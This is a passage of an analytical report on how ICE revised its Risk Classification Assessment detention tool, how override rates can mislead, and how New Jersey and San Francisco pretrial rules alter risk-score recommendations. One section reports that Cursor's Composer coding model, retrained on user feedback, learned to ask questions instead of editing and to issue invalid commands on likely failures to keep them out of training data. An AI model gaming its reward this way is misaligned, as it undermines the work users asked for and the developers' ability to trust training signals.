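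The 2015 version was more lenient than the 2012 version toward people who had arrived before 2014 and had no record. Such a person could be rated a low flight risk even with no family in the country, because a score of 0 now counted as low. The 2012 version would have rated the same person a medium or high flight risk. ICE had made the RCA match the administration's priorities fairly closely, and those included leaving these people alone. Evans and Koulish object that a priority for arrest is not a reason for detention. The government may sensibly decide to deport recent arrivals first, but that doesn't mean they will miss their hearings.

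### The outputs disappear

ICE also removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. This affected everyone the tool would otherwise have recommended for release, however low their risk scores, whereas moving a cut-off affects people with scores near it.

In February 2015, bond became the first option the RCA no longer recommended for anybody. The law still allowed bond, but a supervisor could grant it only by departing from the RCA's recommendation or when the RCA returned "supervisor to determine". For the detainee, the difference was mostly time. A person can pay a bond set by ICE and leave immediately, but without one they have to ask an immigration judge for a hearing and often wait weeks for it in detention.

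This also changed the recommendation for a given combination of risk levels. For a person with a medium public safety level and a high flight risk, the tool recommended "detain with bond" in 2014 and "detain without bond" in 2015. Evans and Koulish note that ICE attached a much heavier consequence to these levels without changing the public safety cut-offs.

After that change the RCA had three possible outputs: release, supervisor to determine, and detain without bond. Officers overrode its release recommendations increasingly often in the spring of 2017, and in June ICE removed release as an output. The scoring records that Evans and Koulish obtained stop before this point, and their 2020 article relies on a Reuters report for the change. Koulish and Evans later dated it to June 2017 using case data. These sources don't establish whether ICE also altered points or cut-offs at the time, but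 it didn't need to do so to stop the tool recommending release. Once that output was gone, even a person with the lowest possible score on both scales could get no better result than "supervisor to determine", which makes no recommendation.

Probably only a modest number of people lost a release recommendation this way. Under the 2015 matrix, people could get one only if both their risk levels were low, which was true in 6,907 of 159,911 cases (4.3%) between February 2015 and October 2016. The share may have been higher by mid-2017, because the Trump administration had dropped the earlier priorities and ICE was arresting more people who posed little risk.

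### What ICE based the changes on

Revising a risk tool can improve it. If released people with drug convictions had gone on to commit more crimes than the 2012 scores implied, raising the points for possession would have made the scores more accurate.

Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had worked this way. They asked for the evidence behind the later scoring changes, as they had for the original factors, and again received no document containing it. The designers had told ICE staff that the method followed "current industry standard risk assessment techniques", but the released records do not describe that standard or compare people's risk levels with what they did after release. The records suggest that the 2014 changes were based on the decisions supervisors were already making and the 2015 changes on the enforcement priorities.

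As part of a legal settlement, the government certified that it had handed over everything it had on three subjects: guidance to supervisors on overrides, the entry of crimes that trigger mandatory detention, and communication with detention centres about vulnerable people. The certification did not cover validation, so ICE could still have a validation study that it never released.

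## What happened to detention decisions after the settings changed?

ICE released a smaller share of the people it assessed with each successive main version of the RCA, and in June 2017 that share fell by about half almost at once. The new settings caused part of the decline. But by then ICE was arresting a different mix of people, and in New York its supervisors were already rejecting most release recommendations before the software stopped making them.

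### Fewer releases under each version

Koulish and Evans counted ICE's final decisions in 454,891 cases from across the country:

| | July 2012 to December 2013 | January 2014 to February 2015 | February 2015 to October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 170,437 | 124,543 | 159,911 |
| Released | 10.4% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Detained, with bond | 16.4% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Detained without bond | 73.2% | 77.8% | 91.5% |

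Bond fell furthest, after ICE removed it from the tool's recommendations in February 2015. Supervisors could still offer it, but they rarely did.

Mandatory detention explains only a small part of the high detention rate. The law that requires ICE to hold people with certain convictions covered about 18% of cases throughout the period, so it can't explain the decline in releases. Without those cases, the release rate for the whole period rises only from 8.1% to 9.3%.

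Expedited removal, a fast-track deportation process, matters more because it covers over half of detainees and leaves risk scores little influence. Koulish and Evans found that of 893 people in expedited removal, ICE released five and offered bond to six. The overall release rate can therefore fall just because ICE arrests more people at the border. Koulish and Evans also estimate that ICE could legally have offered bond to almost 20% of the people in custody.

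ICE released 37% of people with a special vulnerability, such as a serious illness, compared with 6% of everyone else.

ICE appears to have released about as many people as its 2014 matrix recommended, 8.0% of cases compared with 8.5%. Koulish and Evans calculate that the matrix implied release for more than 17%, twice the share ICE released, and attribute the gap to mandatory detention and officer overrides. But they seem to have counted the wrong group. The matrix recommended release for people with a low public safety risk and a low or medium flight risk. There were 6,181 people with a low flight risk and 4,398 with a medium flight risk in that category, or 10,579 in total. Instead of the 4,398, Koulish and Evans seem to have added 15,081 people who, according to the overall totals in their article, had a medium public safety risk and a low flight risk. The matrix referred those cases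 to a supervisor.

The two figures don't necessarily describe the same people. Mandatory detention ruled out release for some of the 10,579, and supervisors released others for whom the tool had made no recommendation. National totals like these can't show how often staff rejected a recommendation to release.

### The change of 5 June 2017

Hausman gets around the changing mix of arrests by concentrating on the days around a single change. His method is a regression discontinuity in time. In its simplest form, the researcher fits one trend line to the release rate before the change and another to the rate after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the date of the change:

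release rate = a + b × t + J × after + c × (t × after)

In this equation, t is the number of days since 5 June 2017, and "after" is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The terms b and c let the trend differ before and after the change. J is the jump at that date, which is the estimated effect of the change.

The method assumes that nothing else affecting release changed abruptly on the same date, and that officers didn't hurry cases through before the change or hold them back until after it. The lines must also capture any trend already under way, because badly drawn lines can make a steep decline look like a jump. Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to the period around June 2017, not to decisions made years later.

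These assumptions are fairly plausible here. New orders on whom to arrest went out in February, so their effects should appear mostly as a trend through the spring and not as a jump in June.

Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. This was the combined effect of ICE removing the release recommendation, changing the flight-risk scores, and cutting referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After these edits, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

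The cut in referrals may have affected more people than the missing release option, though it got much less press attention. Between February 2015 and October 2016, about 22% of cases went to a supervisor without a recommendation, while only 4.3% scored low on both risk scales and so could qualify for release. Cutting 22% by two-thirds leaves about 7%, which is consistent with detention being recommended in more than nine cases out of ten. However, ICE was arresting more low-risk people by 2017, so the group scoring low on both scales had probably grown. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new flight-risk scores from that of the new recommendations.

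He also found that before the change, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time and almost never rejected its detention recommendations. Afterwards, they rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though the tool was recommending detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

### What happened in New York

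The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained records of individual decisions by ICE's New York field office and used them in a 2020 lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker*. The suit challenged what the plaintiffs called a no-release policy, under which the office detained nearly everyone it arrested, including people the law allowed it to free. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) analysed 20,433 of the office's decisions for the plaintiffs.

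The table below covers only people the RCA rated low on both scales. Hausman gives totals for each year and for the periods before and after the change. Subtracting one set of totals from the other gives separate figures for the parts of 2017 before and after the change.

| | People rated low on both | RCA recommended release | ICE released | ICE offered bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
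| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 | 23 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 36 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 1 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 0 | 58% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 | 1 | 79% |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 96% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 97% |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 96% |

The office released 42% of these people in 2016 and 20% in the first five months of 2017, when the tool was still recommending release for almost all of them. At least 117 of those 148 release recommendations did not lead to release. After the change, the release rate fell to 2%.

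Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, cover the same spring for a broader group, everyone in New York with a low public safety risk. Staff overrode about 15% of the recommendations for this group in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The rate dropped in June, once the tool no longer recommended release. Koulish and Evans conclude that officers had in effect trained the algorithm by disagreeing with it. The timing fits that conclusion, and in 2014 ICE had used overrides as a reason to revise the tool. But the White House wanted more detention in 2017, so headquarters might have made the same change even if officers had never objected.

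Hausman says in his declaration that the change in the tool's recommendations "precipitated" the change in New York's decisions. He compares the whole period before 6 June 2017, when the office released about 16% of everyone it assessed, with the period after, when it released under 2%. The yearly figures suggest that most of the decline came earlier and that releases were already rare by June 2017. The office detained 60% of people without bond in 2014, 92% in 2015 and 94% in 2016. The sharp rise in 2015 coincided with the removal of the bond recommendation, but also with the rewritten flight-risk score and new arrest priorities.

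Mandatory detention cannot explain New York's figures after the change. In 2018 the office made 3,288 decisions, releasing 45 people and offering bond to one. It denied release in 1,854 cases that ICE had not marked as mandatory detention. Even if all 46 people released or offered bond were discretionary cases, the office refused release in about 98% of the cases where it had a choice.

In 2018, according to the records, the RCA gave "supervisor to determine" to 144 of the 163 New Yorkers it rated low on both scales and recommended detention for the other 19. The common description of the software as "rigged to provide only one solution: detention" (The Intercept, 2020) is therefore inaccurate. Supervisors could have released most of these 163 people without contradicting the tool, but they detained nearly all of them.

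In 2020 the federal judge in *Velesaca* granted a preliminary injunction against the no-release policy.

### Did the software triple detentions?

When the missing release option became public in 2018, several outlets linked it to a surge in detention. Above the Law (2018), a legal news site, wrote that the change "caused detentions to triple in 2017". Vice reported more than 43,000 people detained, over three times as many as the year before. The figure covers only people ICE detained who had no criminal history.

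The software alone cannot have tripled detentions. If releases fell from 10% of decisions to 5%, detentions rose from 90% to 95%, an increase of about 6%. The effect would be larger for people without a record, since ICE released them more often. But if arrests stayed the same, new settings could triple detentions only in a group where ICE had previously released at least two-thirds of people. In 2016 the New York office was already detaining 58% of its lowest-risk people without bond, so detaining all of them would have multiplied that number by about 1.7.

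The dates don't fit either, because the tool went on recommending release for the first five months of 2017.

Most of the increase must have come from arrests. In February 2017 the Secretary of Homeland Security told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever a person's record. New York then assessed 155 people with two low ratings by 5 June, more than in all of 2016. The software change made ICE less likely to release such people after arresting them.

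### ICE's defence

In a statement quoted in Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, ICE's parent department said it had removed "release" to "better align" ICE's processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement. An ICE spokesman added that staff could override the tool, Above the Law reported. ICE also said that the RCA could still make recommendations about bond, according to Vice. But in New York, Hausman found no bond recommendation in 11,185 cases after 13 February 2015.

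The executive order explains why ICE wanted more detention. A president can set stricter priorities, and if the RCA's purpose was to make field offices follow headquarters, this change served it. But the regulations require a case-by-case decision, based on danger and flight risk, for anyone the law allows ICE to release. Because the RCA could no longer recommend release for anyone, any case for release now had to come from staff.

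ICE's defence therefore depends mainly on staff having been able to override the tool. They did have that power, since ICE still released about 5% of people after the change. But if staff had been using overrides to correct the tool, they should have rejected detention recommendations much more often once it began recommending detention for people they would previously have released. Hausman found only a slight increase in rejections, which supervisors partly cancelled out by overruling officers who chose release.

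The reason staff followed the recommendations is less clear. They may have trusted them, or taken the new version as a sign of what headquarters wanted. ICE officers answer to their supervisors and lack the independence that protects judges if someone they release disappears. If ICE announced the new version to staff, as it had announced earlier ones, the jump Hausman found would include the effects of both the announcement and the software.

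The New York figures suggest that supervisors were following policy rather than trusting the tool, at least for the lowest-risk people. After June 2017, the tool gave no recommendation for most of these people, yet supervisors still detained about 96% of them. Restoring the old settings might not have freed many of them while the same supervisors were following the same policy. Nationally, however, releases suddenly became half as common when the settings changed in June, which suggests that the settings did matter.

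### The RCA in 2025 and 2026

ICE still uses the RCA, or did until recently. The Department of Justice's *Defendants' Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025), filed in a Chicago class action that November, lists 614 people, with columns for public safety risk, flight risk and "RCA Final Decision". The court had ordered the government to specify which of them posed a "high public safety risk" if released.

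ICE's answer to the court did not follow the RCA's ratings. Of the 16 people ICE designated, the RCA had rated only one a high risk to public safety, 11 medium and four low. The RCA had also rated more than 20 other people high, but ICE did not designate them. ICE may have had newer information than the RCA used, or a different idea of what "high" meant.

ICE also uses the tool unevenly. It had no assessment for 33% of the people it detained in fiscal year 2023, according to HSToday. The New York and Newark offices completed every required assessment, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in Houston, which completed 31%, told the inspector general that each field office could "do things their way".

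The tool has mattered less since 8 July 2025, when ICE issued guidance that anyone who had entered the country illegally was ineligible for bond. On 5 September, the Justice Department's Board of Immigration Appeals reached the same conclusion in a ruling that binds immigration judges. Before that, someone ICE refused to release could often get bond from a judge.

This bypasses a risk tool completely, because risk scores don't affect the RCA's recommendation once detention is mandatory. Moving millions of people into the mandatory category therefore has a greater effect than any change to the points or cut-offs. It also doesn't require changing the scoring rules, so they could be identical before and after July 2025.

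Blair and Hausman (2026) found in *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* that 16% of the people ICE arrested and detained inside the country in the last six months of the Biden administration were released within 60 days. By January 2026, the share had fallen to 5%. Among people with no criminal conviction and no earlier removal order, it fell from 35% to 7%. Arrests more than quadrupled over the same period, and ICE was arresting more people of the kind it used to release, so the overall figures understate the change in how it treated similar cases. The release rates include releases by immigration judges as well as by ICE, so they are not comparable with the 5% Hausman found for 2017.

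Detainees can still sue in federal court for their release, and many have won. Blair and Hausman cite a count of more than 100 such lawsuits a day, but ICE was making close to 1,000 arrests a day. The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether ICE's reading of the law is correct.

If ICE loses, it will have to choose whether to detain many of these people, and the RCA's settings could matter again. Outsiders don't know the current settings. The RCA records in the Deportation Data Project's public release end in September 2023, according to Migrant Insider's *The Detention State*. The Marshall Project (2026) reported in July that ICE had not published even its regular detention statistics since 9 April, a delay the agency blamed on government shutdowns.

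## Can a low override rate be a warning sign?

A low override rate can mean that a tool gives good advice, but it can also mean that the agency has changed the tool until it recommends what staff were going to do anyway, or until it makes no recommendation in the cases where staff disagreed with it. ICE made both kinds of changes to the RCA.

### What ICE was trying to fix

In February 2013, a month after the national rollout, supervisors were overriding 25% of the RCA's recommendations. Evans and Koulish found the main causes in an internal ICE briefing. The biggest was expedited removal, where supervisors refused the bond the RCA recommended. The second biggest was drunk driving. In about 30% of cases with a drunk-driving charge or conviction, supervisors detained the person without bond even though the RCA had recommended it.

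The overrides in expedited removal exposed a real mistake in the tool, because the law makes detention mandatory in that procedure. ICE corrected the mistake later in 2013.

The field offices disagreed, however, about how to handle drunk driving cases. Some detained people automatically, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had adopted the RCA partly to make its offices more consistent, so it could have asked the stricter offices to justify their practice. Instead, the tool's designers planned to check the scoring against ICE policy and "make scoring changes, if necessary".

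In a January 2014 memo to its field offices, ICE announced the first big revision of the scoring. ICE said the revision would respond to officers' feedback and bring the tool closer to the agency's priorities and to "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by its staff. ICE expected supervisors to need fewer overrides as a result. Koulish and Evans conclude from this memo and the earlier briefing that ICE used the override rate as a core measure of how well the RCA worked.

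ICE had presented the RCA as a way to estimate whether a person would abscond or endanger the public. A tool tuned to reduce overrides instead estimates what a supervisor will decide. If its estimates were always correct, the override rate would be zero and the tool would add nothing to the decision.

The supervisors were not always harsher than the tool, though. The 2014 revision made release easier for people without a record, so if ICE did follow its staff's decisions, some supervisors must have released people whom the 2012 version would have detained. The revision also let supervisors release, without an override, some people who had returned after a removal order, so some lenient decisions stopped counting as overrides too.

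### How overrides disappear from the record

In an invented example, a tool recommends release for 300 people, and supervisors detain 120 of them anyway. The rate of overrides towards detention is 40%, which worries officials at headquarters. They move a cut-off so that 150 of the 300 cases now get "supervisor to determine" instead of a release recommendation. Those 150 include 100 of the cases that supervisors overrode. The supervisors still make the same decision in every case.

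| | Old cut-off | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommendations | 300 | 150 |
| Cases with no recommendation | 0 | 150 |
| Recorded harsher overrides | 120 | 20 |
| Harsher override rate | 40% | 13% |
| People detained | 120 | 120 |

The override rate falls by two-thirds, but the same 120 people are detained. The supervisor no longer has to write down a reason for departing from the tool in 100 of those cases. The RCA's 2014 revision had this effect on people with one recent drug conviction.

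Suppose officials make the tool recommend detention in those 150 cases instead. Hausman found that ICE officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. If these supervisors behave the same way, they will detain all 150 people, including 50 they used to release. They will override only 20 of 300 recommendations, or 7%, the lowest rate in the example, while the number of people in detention will rise from 120 to 170, the highest in the example.

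The RCA's history is closer to this second scenario. Referrals to supervisors stayed at about 22% of cases, so ICE can't have reduced overrides just by referring more cases. But it did make the tool recommend detention without bond far more often.

Decisions left to staff can still be checked. ICE's 2015 guide usually gave "supervisor to determine" for people who had abused a visa, but a supervisor needed the field office director's approval to detain someone for that reason alone. ICE could have put a similar check on every case that had previously received a release recommendation.

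### Who officers disagreed with

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) examined 1.4 million RCA assessments from 2012 to 2016, covering 19 versions of the tool. They counted written dissents, in which an officer or supervisor disagreed with the recommendation and gave a reason. An officer's dissent is not itself an override, because the supervisor makes the final decision.

They define "punitive bias" as a greater tendency to dissent in low-risk cases than in high-risk ones. By this definition, an officer who dissents at the same rate in both has no punitive bias, however high that rate is.

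A raw gap between the two dissent rates could arise because the cases differ in other ways. Koulish and Calvo therefore use an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists use to study wage gaps. It splits the gap into two parts:

gap in dissent = (difference in average case features × response to those features in high-risk cases) + (difference in responses × average features of low-risk cases)

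The features include the person's flight-risk level, the office's caseload and the number of days to the nearest presidential election. For instance, if low-risk cases tended to come up when offices were busy, the first part would capture the effect of that difference in caseload. The second part is the remainder, which arises because officers respond differently to the same features in low-risk and high-risk cases. Koulish and Calvo treat this remainder as the punitive bias.

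They fitted the model separately to two versions of the RCA, using its public safety ratings:

| | Version 2.3 (2012–13) | Version 6.3 (2015–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent in low-risk cases | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent in high-risk cases | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Part explained by measured features | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Part attributed to punitive bias | 4.7 | 9.9 |

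Officers dissented less under the later version, but the gap widened because they almost stopped dissenting in high-risk cases. Someone watching only the overall dissent rate would have seen an improvement.

"Bias" is a strong word for the second part, because that part also includes the effect of anything missing from the model. For example, the model has no variable for expedited removal, although supervisors in early 2013 were refusing bond in those cases because the law provided for detention. The model also doesn't measure whether the officer or the tool was right. If the tool's low ratings were wrong more often than its high ratings, even a fair officer would object to the low ratings more often.

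The change in the RCA's outputs also makes the two versions hard to compare, and Koulish and Calvo warn against comparing them directly. In 2012 and 2013, a high public safety rating usually led to detention with bond. A supervisor who refused the bond was harsher than the tool, but the study counted the refusal as dissent in a high-risk case, which made the measured bias smaller. By 2015, a high rating led to detention without bond, and staff could not ask for anything harsher. The gap could therefore have grown even if nobody's attitude had changed.

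### Changes under the same version

Officer dissent also fell from 30% to just over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, while the tool remained at version 2.3. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may have been getting used to the tool.

Another possible explanation for this decline is the correction for expedited removal, which removed the largest single cause of overrides. ICE made the correction between February and August 2013, in the middle of the decline. If ICE didn't give the tool a new version number for that change, the tool changed while it was still called version 2.3.

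Under version 6.3, officer dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. Officers should object less as they get used to a tool, so Koulish and Calvo look for a political explanation. In their model, punitive bias under both versions is greater closer to the election.

But each version covers only one election, so anything else that changed steadily over the same months could produce the same result. Under version 6.3, offices got busier as the election approached, with a correlation of −0.85 between days left until the election and the number of cases in an office. Two influences that move together so closely are hard to separate statistically.

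A shorter episode gives somewhat better evidence. On Monday 26 September 2016, the union representing ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump. In the 44 days around the endorsement, officers dissented in 26% of cases with a low public safety rating. The rate rose to 43.5% on the Tuesday after the endorsement and 53.1% on the Wednesday, although neither the tool nor the officers' jobs had changed.

Even here the estimate is shaky. Koulish and Calvo put the endorsement's effect on the gap at 4.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3, which is only just statistically significant by the usual threshold. Trump and Hillary Clinton also held their first televised debate that Monday evening, so the endorsement wasn't the only political news.

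They also found that officers dissented more on Thursdays and less on Fridays. A person's risk of absconding is unlikely to depend on the day an officer opens the file. Overrides partly reflect the people being assessed and partly reflect the officers' work week, so an agency that tunes a tool to match overrides will build both influences into it.

### Did dissent make the scoring harsher?

Koulish and Calvo argue that ICE made the scoring harsher to appease its staff, and the timing is consistent with that. The gap was 14.9 points under version 2.3, and in January 2014 ICE tightened the scoring for people with criminal records. The gap was 18.6 points under version 6.3, and in June 2017, after another surge of overrides, ICE removed the release recommendation.

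Many of the 19 versions differed little or not at all, which leaves only two major revisions within Koulish and Calvo's data, too few to establish a general rule. The second, in 2015, followed President Obama's enforcement priorities. Their decomposition explains patterns of dissent under a fixed version but does not test whether dissent caused the next version. For that, Koulish and Calvo rely on ICE's documents.

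The January 2014 memo is therefore the best evidence of cause, because it gives ICE's reasons for the edits. But one of those reasons was ICE's own priorities, and the memo doesn't show which edits were made for which reason. For 2017, the only evidence is the sequence of events, because there is no comparable document.

### When staff are right

An agency would also be making a mistake if it ignored overrides, because staff meet the person and may know things that the tool has no field for. If hundreds of them independently reject the same recommendation, the tool may well be badly calibrated. The Annie E. Casey Foundation (2006), an American children's charity, includes "Override rates are too high" in the troubleshooting checklists of its guide to juvenile detention screening. The checklists also include a tool that seems to work well for a while before detention rates climb. Together,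 these two checks would catch the second change in the invented example, in which detention rose from 120 to 170, but would miss the first, in which overrides fell and detention stayed the same.

Nebraska's juvenile detention tool shows what a high override rate can reveal if an agency leaves it in the record. Voices for Children, a state advocacy group, reported that 578 of the 1,191 young people detained between September 2013 and August 2014 (48%) had scored low enough for release. That percentage is a share of the young people detained, not of all release recommendations.

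The recorded reasons point to different remedies. In 11.7% of these overrides, a parent was unwilling to take the child home. Finding the child somewhere to stay might help in those cases, but changing the points would not. In 65.8%, officers chose "other" and most often noted that they worried the child would run away. If that worry turned out to be correct, it might justify changing the scoring.

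Finding out requires data on what happened to people after release, because the override rate falls by the same amount either way. In the invented example, supervisors released 50 of the 150 people affected by the new cut-off. Suppose that 10% of people who still get a release recommendation miss court when released. If 20 of the 50 missed court, or 40%, the old cut-off was too lenient and the staff had spotted a real error. If only 5 did, or 10%, the tool had been right about those 50, and the change would look like giving in to the staff.

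Such a comparison has weaknesses. Supervisors presumably released the 50 people they trusted most, so the 100 they detained might have done worse. The sample is also small. If 5 of 50 people miss court, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%.

ICE could have reduced the first problem by looking at how people with drunk-driving records behaved after release on bond, since some offices offered them bond while others detained them automatically. People who can raise $25,000 are not typical, so the results would not have been conclusive, but they would have been evidence about risk, which the records ICE released do not contain.

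### Retraining a model on its users' reactions

ICE officials edited the RCA by hand, but developers of machine-learned systems can now feed users' reactions back into a model automatically and much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe doing this with Composer, Cursor's coding model. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward, and they base the reward on how programmers respond to Composer's work. They can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

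The feedback improved the model. In a test comparing versions on real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

It also produced something very like the no-recommendation outcome. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is sometimes the right response to a vague request, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing. The editing rate would have kept falling steeply if the engineers hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

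The engineers had already found a cruder version of this. At first they discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, such as a faulty instruction to read a file. Composer then started issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Designers can also withhold outputs deliberately. Cursor describes a filter that hides code suggestions that score below 15%, and guesses that the score predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. The filter may spare programmers a lot of bad suggestions, but it also raises the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions that remain.

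These examples show that the problem isn't limited to points systems or immigration officers. No one has tested how a detention tool would behave if an agency retrained it on overrides, but there is reason to expect worse results. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it is better. That is reasonable for a programmer, who has to deal with bad code and can usually find out whether it works. In detention, the user is the supervisor, and the person wrongly detained has no say in the feedback. The supervisor also doesn't find out that the detention was wrong, because of the selective labels problem.

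## How do local rules and staff change a pretrial recommendation before a judge sees it?

The PSA's developer keeps its factors and points fixed, but each jurisdiction decides what recommendations the scores lead to. Many jurisdictions also have rules that bypass the scores when a person faces certain charges, and police choose the charges that trigger those rules. When a tool relies on an interview, pretrial officers also have a lot of influence over the answers that go into the score.

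### The same scores in different places

Suppose a defendant scores 2 out of 6 for missing court and 3 out of 6 for a new arrest on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), with no flag for violence. In San Francisco's pilot of the tool in 2016 and 2017, those scores led to the lightest possible recommendation, release with court reminders and no supervision (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020, *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*). In New Jersey in early 2017, the same scores led to a recommendation of monthly reporting.

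The levels of supervision differ too. San Francisco's lowest level was a phone call twice a week. New Jersey's is one call a month, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). Cook County, which includes Chicago, has its own matrix, which recommends unconditional release for the lowest scores, detention for the highest, and varying levels of supervision in between, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*.

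A matrix can also affect decisions it was not written for. New Jersey police can charge someone with a summons, which lets the person go home, or apply for a warrant, which usually means jail until a first hearing. The state's attorney general first told police to presume they should apply for a warrant if either PSA score was 4 or more. The attorney general's *Directive 2016-6 v2.0* lowered the threshold to 3, because the courts' matrix recommends monitoring starting at a score of 3.

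### Charges that outweigh the scores

San Francisco's matrix was the third of four steps. Staff calculated the scores, then checked the charges for which police had booked the person into jail. If these included robbery, felony domestic violence or any of about ten other offences, the recommendation was "Release Not Recommended", whatever the scores. A violence flag combined with a violent charge had the same effect. Everyone else got a recommendation from the matrix, and staff raised it by one level if any charge was on a second list, which included arson and offences involving a weapon.

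New Jersey has a similar twelve-step process. Not all of its rules are harsher than the matrix. For example, the last step lowers a recommendation against release if state law doesn't allow detention for the charge.

It can be hard for people in court to tell how these rules affected a recommendation. In January 2017, a 20-year-old New Jersey man charged with attempted sexual assault on a child received risk scores of 1 for missing court and 2 for a new arrest, with no violence flag, but the recommendation was still against release. The form gave no reason. His lawyers argued on appeal that such charges produced the recommendation automatically. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey vs. C.W* (2017), neither the prosecutor nor the attorney general's lawyer knew whether that was true, and the judges did not resolve the question.

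There was good reason to doubt the man's low scores, because the PSA does not count juvenile records and he had spent time in juvenile detention after an earlier sexual offence. But the charge-based rule did not take that record into account either, so it could not distinguish him from the defendant in the New Jersey Supreme Court case *State v. S.N.*, who had low scores and no criminal history and also got "No Release Recommended".

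### How New Jersey's rules changed

In April 2017, three months after the state's bail reform took effect, the attorney general's office asked the courts for automatic recommendations against release in more cases (Porrino, 2017). The office wanted them for a range of gun charges, dangerous flight from police in a car, and any crime committed on pretrial release, probation or parole.

The letter's examples included a man accused of pointing a handgun at his stepdaughter's boyfriend. He had the scores described above, 2 and 3, and the judge followed the recommendation of monthly reporting. Prosecutors had not asked for his detention, although the law allowed them to. According to the letter, low scores and release recommendations had created "significant practical obstacles" in cases like his.

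The courts agreed to part of the request. Under the changes announced in New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes*, thirteen weapons offences led to an automatic recommendation against release, and eight others raised the level of monitoring. A new arrest while on pretrial release led to the same automatic recommendation only if the person had charges pending from two earlier releases. The changes did not cover flight from police.

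The courts' administrative director, Glenn Grant, said the changes were based on "a review of empirical data" and concerns from people in the justice system. The PSA's developer had also done an analysis. The announcement gave no figures from the review or the analysis, so readers could not tell how much of the change was based on evidence about risk.

The Appeal reported that fewer than 1% of people released in Cook County on weapons possession charges were charged with a new violent crime before trial, which gives some reason for doubt. But judges may have released the defendants they trusted most, and the results may not hold in New Jersey.

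The legislature then passed a law requiring pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges, including combinations such as aggravated assault with a firearm offence (Grant, 2022, in *Criminal Justice Reform*). The table applies each set of rules to the man accused of pointing the handgun.

| Rules | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2016–17 | Release, with phone calls twice a week |
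| New Jersey, early 2017 | Release, with monthly reporting |
| New Jersey, after the 2017 changes | Release, with one call and one meeting a month |
| New Jersey, since August 2022 | No release |

Only the early 2017 result is from the actual case. The result after the 2017 changes assumes that the eight charges that raised the monitoring level then are the same eight listed in the current rules. His scores are the same in every row, and the PSA's points never changed.

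The 2022 law also gave the recommendation more legal force. In 2018, the New Jersey Supreme Court had ruled in *State v. Mercedes* and *State v. Travis* that a recommendation based only on the type of charge generally could not justify detention by itself. People already in jail could ask judges to reopen their cases if the detention order had relied only on such a recommendation. Grant (2018), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, pointed lawyers to the published framework so they could check whether the charge alone had produced a recommendation.

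The legislature created an exception for the listed gun charges. If a judge finds probable cause, the recommendation against release can now be enough evidence to overcome the usual presumption of release. This is circular because the law dictates the recommendation and then lets a court treat it as evidence, even though it adds no information about the defendant beyond the charge. The prosecution must still show, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would be enough.

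Like ICE, New Jersey made its rules harsher after complaints from the people who worked with them. But it published the new rules, and the public defender took part in the discussions before the 2017 changes. The state still publishes updates. In November 2024, the court added two burglary offences to the framework, about a month after the legislature created them.

### When the charges don't hold up

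Charge-based rules depend on the charges police record in the first hours after an arrest. San Francisco needed a PSA report within 24 hours so that low-risk people could leave jail quickly. The district attorney took about 48 hours to decide what charges to file, so the PSA used the police's booking charges. Lum and colleagues write that officers had wide discretion over these charges and almost no oversight. For example, an officer who found one illegal gun could book the person for three.

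To measure the effect, the researchers collected scanned PSA forms from the city's public defender and matched 1,916 of them to court records. They wrote code that reproduced the tool's rules, and its final recommendation matched the one on the form 97.4% of the time. They then ran each case through the code twice, once with the booking charges and once with only the charges that ended in a conviction. The results cover the 88% of cases in which courts had resolved every charge.

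| | Booking charges | Conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recommendation against release | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Charge-based increase of one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

In 27.4% of cases, the booking charges produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges. About seven in ten of the automatic recommendations against release would not have applied under the conviction charges. The two six-point scores don't depend on the current charge, so they were the same in both runs.

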